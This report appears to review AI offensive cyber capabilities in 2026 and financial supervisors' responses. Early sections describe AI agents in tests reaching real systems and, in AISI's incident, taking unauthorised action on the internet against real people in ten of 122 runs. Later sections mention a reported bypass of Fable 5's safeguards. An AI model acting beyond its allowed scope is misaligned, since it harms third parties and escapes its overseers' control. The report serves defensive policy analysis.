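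Hugging Face reported limited unauthorised access to internal data sets and login details, and found no changes to the parts of its platform that the public uses. The company used AI to detect the intrusion and to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days.

Crisanto and colleagues call the incident "preliminary evidence" that abilities seen in controlled tests can carry over to real systems. This is fair, because Hugging Face was a working company and nobody had weakened its network for a test. But OpenAI had relaxed its usual safeguards and supplied a great deal of computing power, so the incident does not show what a criminal could do with a public product. Crisanto and colleagues also write that the incident does not indicate that models develop malicious objectives on their own. They are concerned instead that an agent could pursue a narrow task by harmful means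 that nobody intended.

Over the summer, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google, like OpenAI's, reached real systems during security tests. Martin reports that in most of these cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

AISI had its own incident. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers and traced them to a test that AISI had run 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs (about 8%), an agent had taken unauthorised action on the internet against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. That rate is high for something nobody asked the agents to do, but it comes from a single task and a deliberately permissive set-up. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

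### A hardened network

By autumn the models in the FSI paper's tables were no longer the strongest. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, compared with 17% for Mythos Preview, although the test conditions may have differed. Astra also scored 100% on a separate benchmark, ExploitBench. When OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, Astra scored 39.0%. The rebuilt version probably better reflects what a bank faces when new flaws are found.

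Whether GPT-6 Astra could defeat good defences was less clear. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an outside test in which the model passed every task in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. But it did not succeed against fully hardened targets, meaning systems with strong protections throughout. It scored 52% on avoiding detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

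On 1 December, AISI published the results of a test designed to address this question. Its new range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network had three separate parts, stricter controls on administrators' access and software that watched individual machines for suspicious behaviour. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that it planted no route into the network, unlike in The Last Ones, where it had placed weaknesses for the model to find.

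The models had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, and AISI gave them no further guidance. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours. The "five hours" in the headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, is well below GPT-6.2 Astra's median, so it cannot describe a typical run. During the runs, the models did original security research, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, tested them and built their own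 tools.

Part of the FSI paper's caution is now out of date. In September, Crisanto and colleagues wrote that the evaluations did not necessarily prove that frontier models could compromise well-defended systems by themselves. That was reasonable for the models they covered, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest OpenAI model in their timeline, failed on Zero Energy. But less than three months after publication, two newer models could reliably compromise a network with serious technical defences.

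Several of the earlier limits remain. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems responded to alerts. A bank's security team would have had most of a day to notice the typical GPT-6.2 Astra run, and Irregular's results on avoiding detection suggest it might well have. The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations use cloud services for at least some of their security. It also had no real users and none of the old systems that accumulate in a large company. Real users and old systems could confuse an attacking model, but they could also give it more weaknesses to exploit.

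The network's defences were not complete either. AISI had to turn off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well with the simulation, and the machines lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the set-up also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, so the test still partly left out the problem of initial access. AISI's result does not flatly contradict Irregular's, because "hardened" can describe quite different sets of defences.

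AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still did not refuse about one request in twelve, and an attacker can try more than once.

OpenAI rates the most dangerous cyber abilities "Critical". A model can reach this rating by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. Before the AISI test, OpenAI had said that it could not rule this out for Astra. The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) and, Constantin reports, told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

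Attackers did not need anything so advanced. A week before AISI's announcement, the NCSC had reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that none of the weaknesses involved were new.

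## Who could use the models: restricted releases, an export order and open-weight rivals

AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off, and in the spring of 2026 few others could use them that way. OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted defenders to have the new abilities before attackers did. OpenAI sold its model to everyone and checked the identity of users who wanted fuller help with security work. Anthropic at first did not release its model to the public.

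### Two ways of restricting a model

OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, came first. OpenAI announced it on 5 February in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), together with GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for cyber tasks. A request to find a flaw in a program reads much the same whether it comes from the program's maker or from a thief, so OpenAI looks at who is asking. The first participants, which OpenAI presented on 16 April in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), ranged from volunteer security teams to large companies.

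GPT-5.5 went on general sale on 23 April. Two weeks later, on 7 May, OpenAI extended the scheme to it and added a more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels of access:

- Ordinary users get GPT-5.5 with the standard safeguards.
- Verified defenders get the same model with fewer refusals, for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking that a patch works.
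- A smaller group that protects critical infrastructure gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, which also helps with simulated attacks on systems the user has permission to test.

In the payroll case, the software company would need the middle level to check its patch thoroughly, and a bank that wanted to test its own network by trying to break into it might need GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI also requires phishing-resistant logins, since a criminal who stole a verified defender's password would get the defender's permissions.

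On 7 April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could look for vulnerabilities. Fortune (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the partners, plus roughly 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The FSI paper puts the number of these additional organisations at over 50, but Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) counts roughly 50 initial partners in total.

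On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. It wrote in the same announcement that a general release would need safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built. One week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic has since said that it doubled its safeguards staff in the month before the launch, but the two announcements are still somewhat hard to reconcile.

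Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on the same day to a small number of Glasswing partners. Their safeguards differ. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check what users ask Fable 5 and what it answers, and when they detect a possible cyber risk, the request goes to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too. According to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), at least 95% of early sessions ran entirely on Fable 5. That figure covers all kinds of users, and a bank's security team would presumably have triggered the classifiers far more often.

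From then on, both companies sold a filtered model to the public and kept a more permissive version for users they had vetted.

### Which financial firms got in

JPMorganChase was the only bank among Glasswing's named launch partners, according to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*. Smaller banks had to rely on it and the technology companies to find flaws in the software they all used. Confidentiality terms kept JPMorganChase from formally passing its findings to community and regional banks until Anthropic relaxed them. In the payroll case, such terms would decide whether a bank that found the flaw with Mythos Preview could warn the other forty.

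According to an article carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, which is not the best authority on either point, Goldman Sachs also had early access, and British banks were still waiting for the model six weeks after an Anthropic executive had said they would get it within the week.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June. Crisanto and colleagues, citing the Financial Times, list the New York Stock Exchange and Swift, the network banks use to send each other payment messages. Giving Swift access probably helped the financial system more than adding another bank would have, because thousands of banks depend on Swift.

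### Caution or publicity

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly because the same ability helps both people who repair software and people who attack it. The company wanted to give defenders a head start before similar models became common, which it expected within 6 to 12 months. It chose partners whose software many others rely on, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

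Critics suspected that the warnings also served as advertising. The FSI paper reports the accusation in a footnote, with a word count from the Financial Times. In 2026 Anthropic had reportedly used the word "risk" 336 times, "safeguard" 121 times and "vulnerability" 128 times, while OpenAI had used them 30, 33 and 10 times. These numbers don't show much without knowing how much each company published. A company that has just announced a programme for finding vulnerabilities will also use that word often, whatever its motives.

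AISI's tests are better evidence, and they support Anthropic's description of what the model could do. They also weaken the idea that only a closed programme would be safe, because OpenAI put a model of roughly equal ability on general sale, with safeguards, 16 days after the Glasswing announcement. Anthropic gave up public sales of Mythos Preview for two months, but it charged its partners for use and got a great deal of attention, so it could easily have had both safety and commercial motives. Banks mainly needed to know whether the danger was real, and the tests are more useful for judging that than Anthropic's motives are.

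### The export order of 12 June

Three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order "unprecedented".

The US government was concerned about a reported way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards that allowed the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed to comply but objected that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could also find them.

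Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. The FSI paper's timeline incorrectly lists Anthropic as disabling access "for all non-US citizens", which is roughly what the order required. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for establishing users' nationality.

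On 26 June, the government restored access to Mythos 5, the more permissive model, for about 100 vetted US organisations, including banks. It withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed in a post on X that exporting the models no longer required a licence, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

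In return, Anthropic had trained a new classifier against the reported method and promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to Glasswing's other partners, including those abroad. A one-line update on 1 July announced that access to both models was restored but did not specify whether every foreign partner was included.

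### When another government controls the switch

The immediate harm to banks outside the United States was probably small. They had had Fable 5 for only three days, hardly long enough to build anything important on it. Anthropic's other models kept working, and its assurance about this seems to cover Mythos Preview too. But a bank that had relied on Fable 5 for a year would have lost it just as suddenly for the same 19 days.

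Anthropic had just opened Mythos Preview to some Australian organisations when the US issued its order. Twelve days later, Therese McCarthy Hockey of the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises Australia's banks, insurers and pension funds, warned in a speech called "Fighting fire with fire" that a bank's defences or other critical work could fail because of "a regulatory decision made overseas". She called this sovereign access risk. She took no position on whether the order was justified.

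A bank should prepare differently for a sovereign access problem than for an ordinary outage. A provider can usually restore service after a technical failure, but it may be unable to do so after a government order, even if its contract promises reliable service. Foreign customers may also wait longer than domestic ones, as they did for Mythos 5.

APRA wants boards to ask who controls access to a model, what happens if the provider withdraws it and what the bank would use instead. A bank in Sydney that uses Anthropic's model and keeps OpenAI's in reserve is protected if one company's service fails, but both companies are American and a broader US export order could cover both. The bank could instead keep an open-weight model on its own machines, where no foreign government can switch it off, but that model would be less capable.

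Anthropic changed its terms again on 6 October, when it launched a larger Cyber Verification Program. Security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access with fewer blocked requests. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), every level includes the company's most capable models, among them Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 at launch, and new models as they appear. Existing Glasswing members move to a level called Specialized Access. A bank that was not invited in April can now apply, much as it could with OpenAI, but sovereign access risk remains because the programme provides only Anthropic's permission, which was not enough in June.

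### Models that nobody can withdraw

All of these arrangements depend on the developer running the model on computers it controls, where it can check who is using the model, watch for misuse, block requests and close accounts. The developer does not have these controls when people run an open-weight model on their own machines. It can still train such a model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it, but someone with the parameters can often undo that training.

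Defenders therefore have a head start only while open-weight models are less capable than closed ones. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The best open-weight model AISI tested, the Chinese GLM-5.2 from June 2026, did about as well on single-skill tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On long simulated attacks it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. In The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got stuck at step 11. AISI treats the result for long attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks to test on.

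Crisanto and colleagues report the four to seven months correctly, but some of their other statements on the subject are less careful. They say AISI estimated that DeepSeek V4, another Chinese open-weight model, is about eight months behind. AISI's article gives five months for single-skill tasks, and for The Last Ones it reports only that DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older. They also write that the latest open-weight models perform "comparably to leading closed source models", based partly on general and programming benchmarks published by the developer of one such model, Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, when AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 on offensive cyber tasks, it did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading US models. Kimi K3's safeguards blocked neither exploit development nor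 attacks.

AISI's estimate would put an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview, which was announced on 7 April, between August and November. These dates are rough because AISI measured how long open-weight models had taken to match closed models from before April. It warned that open-weight models might not repeat the unusually large jump that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. They might take longer to catch up, or a single release might close much of the gap at once.

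Not every bank got the full head start. JPMorganChase could start looking for flaws in April, while an organisation that joined Glasswing in June had eight weeks less. A bank outside the programme had to wait for others to find the flaws and for software makers to release patches, which it then had to install. The organisations in Verizon's data took a median of 43 days to patch a known vulnerability fully, so four months is enough for only about three rounds of repairs at that pace. The head start also offers no protection against criminals who get a closed model to help them, as the attacker in Mexico did.

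### What an attack costs

The FSI paper gives two sets of cost estimates that seem to contradict each other. Both are for about 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text in which developers measure and charge for a model's work. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate in the July Bulletin what a full attack would cost, and AISI gives the cost of one run on a cyber range:

| Model | July Bulletin, full attack | AISI, one test run |
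|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | $5,000–10,000 | not given |
| Claude Opus | about $1,000–2,000 (Opus 4.8) | $85 (Opus 4.5 and 4.6) |
| GLM-5.2 | not given | $46 |
| DeepSeek | $50–100 | $1.19 (V4-Pro) |

Crisanto and colleagues give figures of $85 for Claude Opus and $5,000 to $10,000 for Mythos Preview without explaining the difference, so a reader could conclude that Mythos Preview costs 60 to 120 times as much to run. By the July Bulletin's method, it costs about five times as much. The rest of the difference comes from how the two sources calculate costs.

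Neither source fully explains its calculation, but the published prices give a good idea of what happened. Anthropic charged Glasswing partners $25 per million tokens of input, the text that goes into the model, and $125 per million tokens of output, the text it produces. At those prices, 100 million tokens would cost $2,500 if they were all input and $12,500 if all output. The July Bulletin's range implies that output makes up between a quarter and three quarters of the total. That share seems high for an AI agent, which at each step typically reads the record of its work so far and adds a little to it.

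AISI's estimate of $85 for 100 million tokens is too low for the standard prices. Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* puts the price of Opus 4.8 at half that of Fable 5, which works out to $5 per million input tokens. If the older Opus models cost the same, 100 million tokens would cost at least $500, about six times AISI's figure. The most likely explanation is that AISI counted the large discount developers give on text a model has recently processed, and Aldasoro and colleagues did not. The discount matters because an agent rereads the same text many times. For DeepSeek, the two estimates differ by a factor of 40 to 80, so a price cut or a different version of the model may also have contributed.

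AISI's lower figures are probably closer to what an attacker would pay for the tokens, since they come from actual runs. They are still approximate, because AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other providers. The July Bulletin's figure for Mythos Preview was out of date when it was published, because Mythos 5 had been available since June at $10 and $50 per million tokens. At those prices, the same calculation would give between $2,000 and $4,000.

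None of these amounts would deter a criminal group that expects to steal millions from a bank. But the table's prices are per attempt, and the cheap models failed every attempt at The Last Ones. A cheaper model does save money on tasks it can do reliably. For tasks that both models could solve every time, AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. At $1.19 a run, an attacker could afford thousands of attempts at a bank's network, but the attempts would achieve little if the model got stuck at the same step each time.

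## The rules banks already had and how supervisors applied them, April to August 2026

Financial supervisors already had plenty of rules and guidance they could use to influence how well banks prepared, though they had no control over who could use the models or what an attack cost.

### What the standards already asked for

The international bodies did not write this guidance for frontier AI, but much of it applies whatever tools an attacker uses. According to *When machines attack*, the main texts ask for the following:

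- The CPMI and IOSCO guidance of 2016 is for the operators of payment and settlement systems, not for ordinary banks. They should strengthen their ability to prevent cyberattacks, respond to them and recover.
- The FSB's collection of effective practices, from 2020, covers how a firm handles a cyber incident. The board should set clear and achievable goals for response and recovery and check that the firm meets them, while senior managers put the procedures in place.
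- Under the Basel Committee's principles for operational resilience, from 2021, a bank should identify its critical operations and map what they depend on. It should also test its recovery plans against severe but plausible scenarios. Together with principles on operational risk from the same year, they call for a written IT policy that covers patching.
- The Basel Committee's principles on third-party risk, from 2025, concern suppliers. A bank should keep a register of how critical each supplier is and how easily the bank could replace it. Contracts should settle who is responsible for security, oblige the supplier to report incidents and give the bank rights to information and audits.
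- The IAIS paper of 2026 asks insurers to decide in advance how much disruption they can accept, keep an up-to-date inventory of critical services and suppliers, and test their defences regularly.

All five texts are guidance and bind a firm only if its country has adopted them. In the payroll case, a bank that had followed the Basel texts would know which services depended on the flawed program and would have a tested plan for paying salaries without it. It could still patch too late, because none of the five, as the FSI paper summarises them, sets a deadline in days for installing a patch.

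The FSI paper's annex compares the FSB, Basel Committee and IAIS texts, but its entries are not all of the same kind. Some entries in the Basel Committee's column describe what the Committee has seen banks do, such as using AI to spot unusual activity, rather than what banks should do. Several entries in the FSB's column come from a 2026 draft on AI adoption that the FSB had published only for consultation.

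The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is a law that requires banks and insurers in every EU country to manage their IT risks, report major incidents, test their systems and control risks from technology suppliers. It has applied since 17 January 2025, and BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, is the country's hub for incident reports, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks in BaFin's focus 2026* (2026).

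### South Africa and Japan

Two of the earliest responses to Mythos Preview came on 24 April, 17 days after Anthropic announced it. In one of them, a three-page communication, South Africa's Prudential Authority (2026), the arm of the central bank that supervises banks and insurers, told every firm it supervises that the new abilities were real but did not signal an immediate crisis for South African finance. It said its supervisors would now pay less attention to whether firms knew about the danger and more to whether they could act in the short time an attack might leave them.

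The Prudential Authority wanted firms to deal first with the flaws that attackers can most easily exploit, rather than with as many flaws as possible. It singled out "N-day" vulnerabilities, which are already public, especially in old systems and suppliers' software. In the payroll case, the flaw becomes an N-day when the software company publishes its notice. The advice was sensible because the organisations in Verizon's data had left so many known flaws open.

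In Tokyo, Japan's financial supervisor met the heads of the country's three largest banks, the governor of the Bank of Japan and the head of the Tokyo Stock Exchange on the same day. The finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, then announced a working group that she likened to a Japanese version of Project Glasswing, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026). The comparison is generous, because Glasswing gave its members a model to use, while the Japanese group was to discuss procedures, defences and contingency plans. The group had 36 members, including the Japanese units of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to teiss' *Japan's bank regulator sets up forum to counter Mythos-powered cyber threats*.

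The group first met on 14 May, and eight days later the Financial Services Agency sent firms nine measures that the group had compiled. The agency's *Short-Term Measures for Financial Institutions* (2026) is the most practical official document of the period. It assumes that software makers will release more patches than banks can install, and that banks cannot greatly expand their IT staff in the short term. Banks should therefore identify their most important services, such as internet banking, and concentrate on those by closing unused network ports, removing unneeded administrator accounts and moving staff over from other IT projects. Where a bank cannot patch quickly, it should add other protection, such as a filter that blocks traffic aimed at the flaw.

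A footnote gives firms about one month, as a general guideline, to carry out the nine measures, a detail missing from the FSI paper. This is not a deadline for installing any particular patch. One month looks optimistic, because one measure is to upgrade systems that their makers no longer support, which can be a large project at a bank.

The Financial Services Agency told banks to keep to the basics, partly because AISI had not established that the models could defeat well-defended systems. Newer models have since got through AISI's hardened Zero Energy network, so that reason is weaker, but the basics are hardly less necessary.

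### Australia's two letters

On 30 April, APRA (2026) wrote to all the firms it supervises. The letter is mainly about firms' own use of AI, which APRA had examined at a group of large banks, insurers and pension funds in late 2025. It mentions Mythos in only one paragraph.

The findings were still relevant to the new danger. Many boards were still acquiring the technical knowledge to question management about AI, and APRA thought they relied too much on vendors' presentations. Some firms depended heavily on one provider for several uses of AI, and few had tested how they would replace it. Six weeks later the US export order showed that a firm might have to replace its provider suddenly. APRA threatened enforcement against firms that fail to control AI risks, but said in its press release that it was not proposing additional requirements "at this stage".

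The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates financial markets and services, followed on 8 May with a letter listing twelve steps. ASIC (2026) told firms to act without waiting for "perfect clarity", but said the steps were "not new expectations". Firms could evidently be penalised for poor cyber security under the existing rules, without any special provision for AI. Earlier in the year, FIIG Securities had been ordered to pay 2.5 million Australian dollars over cyber security failures, in a court case brought by ASIC.

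### Germany, the United Kingdom and New York

BaFin's president, Mark Branson, announced a new division for "IT spotlight" inspections at the agency's annual press conference on 12 May. *Germany's finance watchdog to make targeted inspections amid 'substantial' AI risks* (Sims, 2026) quotes him as saying that these take far less time than full reviews, so BaFin can do more of them. Branson also said that firms must patch vulnerabilities "far more quickly", according to FStech's *BaFin warns of increasing cyber risks as it increases tech inspections*. He did not say how quickly, but inspectors can at least find out how long a bank takes. Most other authorities were sending firms letters and relying on them to act.

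According to *Claude Mythos*, a summary by the German banking association Bankenverband, BaFin considered DORA and good everyday security a solid foundation but thought firms needed additional measures, including the capacity to assess and repair a growing number of flaws quickly.

On 15 May the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Treasury issued a joint statement for British firms. They wrote that the cyber abilities of current models "are already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve". This goes further than AISI's conclusion in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks. The practical advice, which is more cautious, covers governance, vulnerabilities, suppliers, protection, and response and recovery. A closing note explains that the statement is not intended to introduce new expectations.

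New rules may still follow in Britain. UK Finance (2026), the banking industry's trade association, reports that the Bank of England and its supervisory arm, the Prudential Regulation Authority, plan to consult on how firms manage cyber and IT risk, taking frontier AI into account. The Bank is also considering AI scenarios for the tests in which specialists attack a firm's systems with the firm's permission.

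New York's Department of Financial Services published guidance on 21 May, which Crisanto and colleagues describe in a footnote but leave out of the FSI paper's table of responses. The department listed measures that firms should consider in a "heightened cyber security threat environment", such as one caused by the release of a model that materially changes cyber risk. The measures include leaving fewer systems exposed to attackers, improving detection and preparing to recover. The guidance is not specific to Mythos Preview, so the department can use it again when a stronger model comes out.

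### Hong Kong

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) sent a circular, *Strengthening Cyber Resilience amid Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Cyber Threats* (2026), to the chief executives of all banks on 2 June. HKMA asked the banks to review their defences on the assumption that attacks will become faster and more frequent, improve their recovery plans, and protect their data against attackers who want to destroy it. The securities regulator issued its own circular the same day, according to Gibson Dunn's *Hong Kong Regulators Call for Strengthened Cyber Resilience Against AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026).

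When the circular went out, the HKMA was also developing a way to test whether banks can respond to a break-in and recover from it. A trial with selected banks was due in late 2026. The new test would fill a gap, because existing tests had concentrated on preventing and detecting attacks.

Part of the HKMA's approach has the force of law. Hong Kong's ordinance on critical infrastructure places duties on designated operators, including some banks. The HKMA supervises the organisational and preventive duties, while a separate commissioner handles incident reporting and response. A code explaining how banks can comply took effect on 2 June, the date of the circular. The FSI paper's table leaves out the ordinance and the code, which makes Hong Kong's response look more voluntary than it was. For banks that are not designated, however, the circular adds only supervisory expectations.

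### The European Central Bank's deadline

The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, set the firmest deadline. Claudia Buch, who chairs its supervisory board, wrote to the banks' chief executives on 7 July asking for an action plan by 31 October (Buch 2026, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*). She wanted each plan to set out concrete measures, the resources for them, who was responsible and when the bank would finish.

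The plan had to cover short-term work to patch faster, improve monitoring and check that oversight of suppliers was adequate, starting with systems that outsiders can reach over the internet. It also had to cover longer-term work to replace outdated technology and strengthen crisis arrangements. The ECB's supervisory team for each bank was to discuss the plan and follow its progress, and the ECB intended to compare all the plans and share its conclusions with the banks.

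A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* calls the letter a "material escalation" of what supervisors expect. That fairly describes the pressure on banks, but the letter is based on DORA and creates no new rule. The deadline applied only to the plan, and each bank could propose its own dates for the work. AISI estimated that open-weight models might match Mythos Preview as early as August, so a bank that waited until its plan was finished might start too late. Buch did ask banks to assess the threat without delay and take immediate measures. She also wanted them to deal with weaknesses that inspectors had already found, some in a 2024 stress test.

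The ECB also freed up time for banks by postponing its yearly questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027. It was willing to consider changes to other supervisory work case by case. The people who fill in a supervisor's questionnaire may also be needed to secure the bank's systems.

The European Systemic Risk Board published a warning on the same day. The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets were working with national supervisors to clarify what firms must do under the existing rules, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026).

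### Canada, Spain, Singapore and the United States

The FSI paper covers the other four jurisdictions more briefly. Canada's bank and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published two bulletins in 2026, one on generative AI and AI agents and one on frontier AI. The office expects boards to receive timely information on how faster attacks could affect a firm's ability to prevent, detect and recover from them. In its spring financial stability report, the Bank of Spain asked banks for better quality control when they develop and introduce software, which is useful because a flaw removed before release doesn't need an emergency patch.

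The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) and the local banking association set up a joint taskforce to share information, improve defences and write guidance. Both May and July have been given as its start date. July is better supported, because *When machines attack* cites an MAS announcement of 28 July whose title states that the two bodies "establish" the taskforce, although the members could have begun talking earlier.

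In the United States, Michelle Bowman directed her speech of 1 May and her statement to Congress of 4 June mostly at other officials. She wanted supervisors to keep up with the technology, talk regularly with banks of all sizes and review their own rules, and she argued for leaving banks some flexibility in how they adopt AI. New York's guidance gave banks more specific steps to take.

### Which texts set a date or a duty

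The seven most detailed texts differ in how much they oblige a firm to do:

| Authority and date | New date or task | Existing rules behind it |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 24 April | No date | Joint Standard on cyber security, which remains binding |
| APRA, 30 April | No date, but a threat of enforcement | APRA's prudential standards |
| ASIC, 8 May | Discuss the letter at the board, no date | Legal obligations of licensed firms |
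| United Kingdom, 15 May | No date | Operational resilience rules |
| Japan, 22 May | Nine measures in about a month, as a guideline | The agency's cyber security guidelines |
| Hong Kong, 2 June | Review defences, no date | Supervisory requirements and, for designated banks, the critical infrastructure ordinance |
| ECB, 7 July | Submit a plan by 31 October | DORA |

Only the ECB set a calendar date by which every firm it wrote to had to submit something. ASIC's request that boards discuss its letter is small but easy to check. The other texts mostly urge firms to do more under rules that already bind them. They can still have consequences, because a bank warned in writing by its supervisor will find it hard to plead ignorance after a breach.

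### Five questions compared

The same texts can be compared on what they ask of boards, how fast they want firms to patch, and how they treat recovery, suppliers and the sharing of information:

| Authority | Boards | Patching | Recovery | Suppliers | Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Settle in advance who decides on containment and recovery | Treat public flaws as urgent | Automate detection and response | Check their connections continuously | Nothing specific between firms |
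| APRA | Know enough about AI to challenge managers | "Timely" | Have a fallback where AI supports critical work | Map suppliers' own suppliers and plan exits | Nothing specific between firms |
| ASIC | Ask for evidence, not only assurances | "Promptly" | Keep and practise response plans | Watch for dependence on shared providers | Use the national cyber agency's advice and alerts |
| United Kingdom | Understand the risk and fund the response | Faster, more often and at scale | Recover quickly | Be ready for many flaws in suppliers' software | Work through CMORG |
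| Japan | Top executives lead the work | Highest risks first, with less testing where justified | Prepare to suspend services | Check contracts and staffing | Use the industry's information-sharing body |
| Hong Kong | Nothing specific | Check that existing arrangements are fast enough | Test scenarios and review backups | Check that they can help in a recovery | Join in through a new task force |
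| ECB | Review budgets, staffing and risk limits | Prepare for more frequent and larger rounds | Practise for fast and widespread attacks | Put rapid repairs into contracts | Use existing trusted networks |

The most useful requests to boards concern decisions rather than knowledge. If intruders get into the payroll program at three in the morning, directors who have taken a course on AI are of limited help unless someone on duty has the authority to switch the program off. In August, after a series of meetings with firms, APRA and ASIC published questions for boards to ask about this. APRA and ASIC's *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026) describes a board as having a "priority gap" if it would be debating its key decisions for the first time during an incident.

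### How fast is fast enough

None of the seven texts sets a deadline in days or hours for installing a patch. Britain's Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG) came closest in its voluntary June guidance, where it said it expected repair times to fall from weeks to days and in some cases to hours. A Bank of England official and a UK Finance executive co-chair the group, whose members include banks, insurers and the operators of payment and trading systems.

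Supervisors have good reasons not to set one time limit for fixing every flaw. A bank can patch a single web server much faster than a payment system that hundreds of other programs depend on, and a fixed limit could make it rush to fix a harmless flaw while a dangerous one waits. But without any figure, supervisors and banks can mean different things by "promptly". A supervisor who thinks the 43-day median in Verizon's data is too slow has to base that argument on the risk, because a bank that takes that long has not missed a stated limit.

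Faster patching can also cause failures, because testing takes up much of the time between a patch's release and its installation, and a bank that tests less will sometimes break its own systems. Japan's agency discusses this most openly. It allows banks to narrow their tests after weighing the risk of failure against the risk of delay, and it warns top executives that failures may become more common as a result. The British authorities and the ECB mention the problem more briefly, and UK Finance expects that shorter repair times could cause outages and tire staff.

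Supervisors will have to decide how to treat a bank whose payroll service goes down for an afternoon because the bank installed a patch quickly. If they treat it like any other outage, the bank will test patches for longer next time. Crisanto and colleagues report that the Institute of International Finance, a global association of financial firms, has argued for more tolerance of planned downtime. Banks would benefit from such tolerance, but the argument is sound as long as the downtime is planned and brief. The Japanese measures go further and call for banks to set criteria for suspending a service themselves when the danger of an attack is high.

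### When prevention fails

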